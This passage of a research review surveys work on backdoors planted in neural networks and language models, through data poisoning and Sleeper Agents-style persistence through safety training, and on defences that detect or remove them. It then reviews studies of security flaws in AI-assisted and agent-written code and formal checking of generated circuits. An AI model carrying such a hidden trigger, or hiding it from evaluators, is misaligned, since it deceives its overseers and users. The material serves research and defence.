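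Another remedy is for the trainer to prove mathematically that the training was honest. SafetyNets, a paper Garg co-wrote, covers only proofs that a server ran a finished model correctly. A proof of honest training would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take much more work than the training itself. It would suit only customers who are buying computing power, because a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

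*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. If the attacker's training run can learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn the same rule, so the rule cannot be as hard to recover as a cryptographic key. But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, which the buyer of a BadNet normally lacks. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

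### Poisoned language models

"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that backdoors in language models can survive much heavier retraining than the Swedish road-sign model received. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour and train it away. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

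Those researchers controlled the training, but an outsider who can only put text on the internet could poison only a small share of a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how small that share could be. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor, which was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%.

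The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages may therefore be able to poison even a large model.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and more complex ones may take more examples to teach. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. "Sleeper Agents" did test later safety training, but on backdoors planted after the initial training on large amounts of text.

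One possible defence is to test each batch of data separately before training on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this can miss dangerous data. They generated 5,000 lists of numbers with a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

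They found a similar effect with handwritten digits, the setting of the first *BadNets* experiment. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A network trained on these, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, read only 9.8% of patched images of those other four digits as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. It was lower without the clean images because the network could learn to link the label 7 to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 instead of to the patch.

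Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple statistical model. The fraction $L$ of the unwanted behaviour that appears with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76.

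Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to stop a backdoor, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it helped to create one. A defender who tests a suspicious batch should therefore also test a model trained on the full mixture. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in the German experiment, the model no longer learned to answer in German. They suggest that developers could also remove or standardise unique templates and tags that identify the model behind each example, but have not tested this. Apart from the digit network, their evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models.

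Researchers are also developing ways to find or remove backdoors in finished language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method was less reliable against models trained to evade it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of another detection method on a model with a backdoor like those in "Sleeper Agents". It found phrases close to the trigger, but none set off the backdoor.

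*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) applies the idea of removing selected neurons to language models. It reports that words other than the original trigger can also activate a backdoor, so blocking one known phrase may not be enough.

A Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It had more trouble with six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them, but not all.

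## Whether AI assistants make code less secure

A code assistant, a language model that suggests or writes program code, can produce insecure programs without a backdoor because it learns from public code, some of which has flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad, Tan, Dolan-Gavitt and Karri measured how often Copilot, which GitHub had released two months earlier, suggested flawed code. Garg was not an author of the paper. According to NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*, Pearce noticed Copilot adding security flaws to personal projects and contacted colleagues, including Karri and Dolan-Gavitt, and they came up with the idea for the study.

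### Scenarios that invite flaws

The study used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw, each called a CWE. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a particular CWE. Of these, 54 covered 18 CWEs from MITRE's list, 17 varied the wording and surrounding code of a single task, and 18 asked for circuit designs in Verilog.

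They requested up to 25 suggestions for each scenario and got 1,689 usable programs. They checked most with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans code for known flaws, and the rest by hand. They looked only for the CWE that each scenario was about.

In one scenario, a C program generates three random numbers and is about to convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved 32 characters of memory for each number. A number of that type can need 48, so CodeQL reported that the program might write past the end of the reserved memory, the most dangerous flaw on MITRE's list. The overflow would not happen in this program, because the random numbers on the researchers' Linux system have at most ten digits before the decimal point. Pearce and colleagues counted code that matched a known weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

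About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. In the 54 scenarios from MITRE's list, the rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python. For Verilog, it was 28%. In the reprint of *Asleep at the Keyboard?* in Communications of the ACM, the researchers write that every scenario produced vulnerable code at least once, but their table includes one where none of the 18 programs was vulnerable.

The surrounding code made a large difference to how often suggestions were vulnerable. The 17 variations all concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the file already contained a safe database function, none of 18 were, and when it contained an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Asking for code "in a secure manner" did not help: 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable.

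Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a flaw was likely, and they acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial, so the 40% is not the flaw rate of everyday code. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, cite another study that gave Copilot general programming problems and found certain CWEs in only about 2% of its answers. That study used a different scanner, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of tasks clearly matters. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* also did not compare Copilot with human programmers. Programmers working alone might have made the same mistakes just as often, and programmers using Copilot might have rejected its bad suggestions.

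### A randomised trial with students

Garg co-wrote "Lost at C" with Gustavo Sandoval, Pearce, Teo Nys, Karri and Dolan-Gavitt to compare the security of code written with and without an AI assistant. They recruited 105 people, mostly from two NYU software courses, randomly assigned them to the two conditions, and analysed the code of the 58 who submitted any.

Participants had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list, such as ones to add an item, remove one, or save the list to a file. They worked in C, where programmers must manage memory themselves and can easily make serious errors. They could search the internet but not ask other people for help. The assistant imitated Copilot. Whenever a user stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, it sent the preceding code to OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model and displayed a suggested continuation.

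Automatic scanners missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms, so three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from. This took them 22 hours. They called a flaw severe if its type was on MITRE's list of 25.

The assisted group completed more functions and passed more tests, but the differences were not statistically significant. For security, Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse than those of the alternative. An ordinary test starts by assuming that the groups are the same, so a small study can easily fail to find a real difference. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the assisted group is worse by more than a set margin, and the data have to overturn that assumption. With a margin of 10%, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$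 as the average number of flaws per line in the assisted and control groups, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: \mu_1 > 1.1\,\mu_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: \mu_1 < 1.1\,\mu_0.$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the assistant if the assisted group's true rate were 10% higher. Researchers usually reject $H_0$ when the p-value is below 0.05. For severe CWEs per line, p was 0.04 in functions that compiled and 0.06 in functions that also passed the tests. Sandoval and colleagues describe both results as significant, but 0.06 is slightly above the usual threshold. They took the 10% margin from medical research and acknowledge that software security has no agreed figure.

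### Flaws per line and flaws per function

The assisted group had fewer severe CWEs per line, with an average up to 22% lower. But it had more per function. In functions that compiled, the researchers counted 451 severe CWEs in 204 functions for the assisted group, or 2.21 each, and 290 in 139 for the control group, or 2.09 each. The two measures are related by

$$\frac{\text{flaws}}{\text{function}} = \frac{\text{flaws}}{\text{line}} \times \frac{\text{lines}}{\text{function}}.$$

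If an assistant encourages longer code, flaws per line can fall while each function becomes less secure. For example, a 20-line function with 2 flaws has 0.10 flaws per line, while a 25-line version with 2.2 flaws has 0.088. The per-line figures are also averages over participants, whereas the per-function figures pool everyone's functions.

The published totals do not match the rows for individual functions. Those rows add up to 443 severe CWEs in 226 functions for the assisted group, or 1.96 per function, and 306 in 169 for the control group, or 1.81 per function. The assisted group is still worse, by 8% rather than 6%. About half of this gap comes from assisted users completing more of the functions that were hard to write safely. For functions that passed the tests, the assisted group is slightly worse in the published totals, but the groups are almost level in the rows, at 2.11 and 2.13.

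The gap per function is smaller than the 10% margin by either count, but the study is too small to establish non-inferiority, because the true gap could be well above 10%. The total number of severe flaws was also about 50% higher in the assisted group's code, mainly because that group wrote more code. A company that uses an assistant to produce more software might end up with more flaws even if the rate per function stays the same.

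### Where the flaws came from

Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code by matching the final text to suggestions that participants had accepted. Participants had written 63% of the flaws themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, some of which they had edited. They had also written 60% of the lines, so suggested code was about as flawed as their own.

One type of flaw, though, often originated with the assistant. A program has to copy the text of an item's name to store it safely. Many participants stored only the text's memory address, which may later hold something else. For 17 of the 24 assisted users with this flaw, it first appeared in a suggestion. One user received 69 suggestions containing it and accepted five.

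### How far the result goes

Sandoval and colleagues concluded that assistants "do not introduce new security risks", which is more than the trial can show. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but 47 of the 105 people then dropped out. The assistant may have affected who stayed, for instance by keeping weaker programmers from giving up. The final groups were about the same size and had similar experience with C, but the assisted group included seven second-year undergraduates and the control group only two.

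The trial also covered only one task, in one language, with a model that is now very old. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (June 2026), Sandoval accepts several of these limits. Sandoval writes that programmers make so many errors in C, with or without an assistant, that the errors could hide a difference between the groups, and that the answer "could flip" for web software. Sandoval also stresses that code can be no worse than the control group's and still be unsafe. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large increase in severe flaws per line on this task, but not against a moderate increase in flaws per function or a large increase in other settings.

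A Stanford-led trial published the same year did find a difference. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks and gave 33 of them access to an assistant.

| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
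| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text (C) | 21% | 14% |

Assisted participants did worse on every task except the one in C, where Perry and colleagues considered the result inconclusive. Yet on all five tasks they rated their own answers, on average, as more secure than the control group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, people who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less than people who gave insecure answers did.

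The evidence for less secure code is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Some differences on individual tasks were significant. For example, 36% of the assistant group's database answers were open to SQL injection, against 7% of the control group's. But the control group had only 14 people, so that 7% is one person. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were roughly half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

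Neither trial found a clear effect in C, so their results differ less than their conclusions do. The Python and JavaScript tasks often depended on choosing a safe library or method, and an assistant can suggest an unsafe one. In the shopping list task, most people forgot the same memory checks with or without help. Perry and colleagues also used a stronger model than the other trial, gave participants two hours instead of two weeks, and graded whole answers instead of counting flaws per line.

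*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial with professionals. The researchers asked 44 freelance developers to complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to get permission to read a user's Gmail. Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, helped the developers produce working code but did not significantly improve the code's security. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

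### Code from newer models and agents

Recent tests of models working alone still find many flaws, but the results depend heavily on the tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote vulnerable code for 48% to 62% of 500 prompts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed, with no improvement in newer or larger models. It also cites a survey of 7,703 GitHub files labelled as AI-written, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable CWE. The survey is closer to everyday use, though scanners miss some flaws and people had probably reviewed or edited the files.

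The most demanding of these tests is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers started with 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software. They removed the flawed function, the whole file or a larger part of the program, and asked an AI agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They then ran one set of tests to see whether the new code worked and another that attacked the running program.

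The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. But the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1% of them. For every agent, at least 65% of the working programs failed the security tests. Getting better at coding in general has evidently not made these agents write secure code by default.

Like the scenarios in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, these tasks overstate the everyday flaw rate. Wu and colleagues selected places where human developers had made a mistake, favoured difficult cases, and did not test people on the same tasks. Mousavi and colleagues describe an earlier study that placed Copilot in situations where humans had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the vulnerability about 33% of the time. This doesn't show that Copilot was safer than humans, because the study included only cases where humans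 had failed.

Even so, tests of models working alone matter more now than they did in 2022. In "Lost at C", people wrote 60% of the lines and could reject any suggestion. An agent can write the whole program, and Wu and colleagues note that users check whether the program works but rarely read its code. With less human review, an agent's mistakes are more likely to reach the finished product.

### Checking circuits by proof

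Garg's later work on AI-written hardware code uses mathematical proof to check what a model produces. In *VeriThoughts* (2025), Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, including Garg as last author, built a collection of more than 20,000 Verilog examples for training and testing models. They started with existing circuit designs and had one model write a task description for each. A second model wrote a new design from the description alone, and the program Yosys then compared it with the original.

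Yosys joins the two designs into one circuit that gives both the same inputs and signals when their outputs differ. It then searches for inputs that trigger the signal. If it proves there are none, the designs are equivalent. An ordinary test tries only selected inputs, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) explains in comparing *VeriThoughts* with an older benchmark.

Yubeaton and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors in the 50 that Yosys had passed. Of the 50 it had rejected, 33 had a wrong description, 8 had a wrong new design, and 9 had both. They also used the collection to train a model with 14 billion weights, which got 78.5% of the benchmark's designs right on the first try. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.6%.

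This method tests whether a circuit matches a reference design, not whether it is secure, so a faithful copy of a flawed reference passes. For circuits with memory, the published script appears to check only the first 50 time steps, so it could miss a hardware Trojan that activates later. Outside a benchmark, an engineer who asks a model for a new circuit usually has no trusted design to compare it with.
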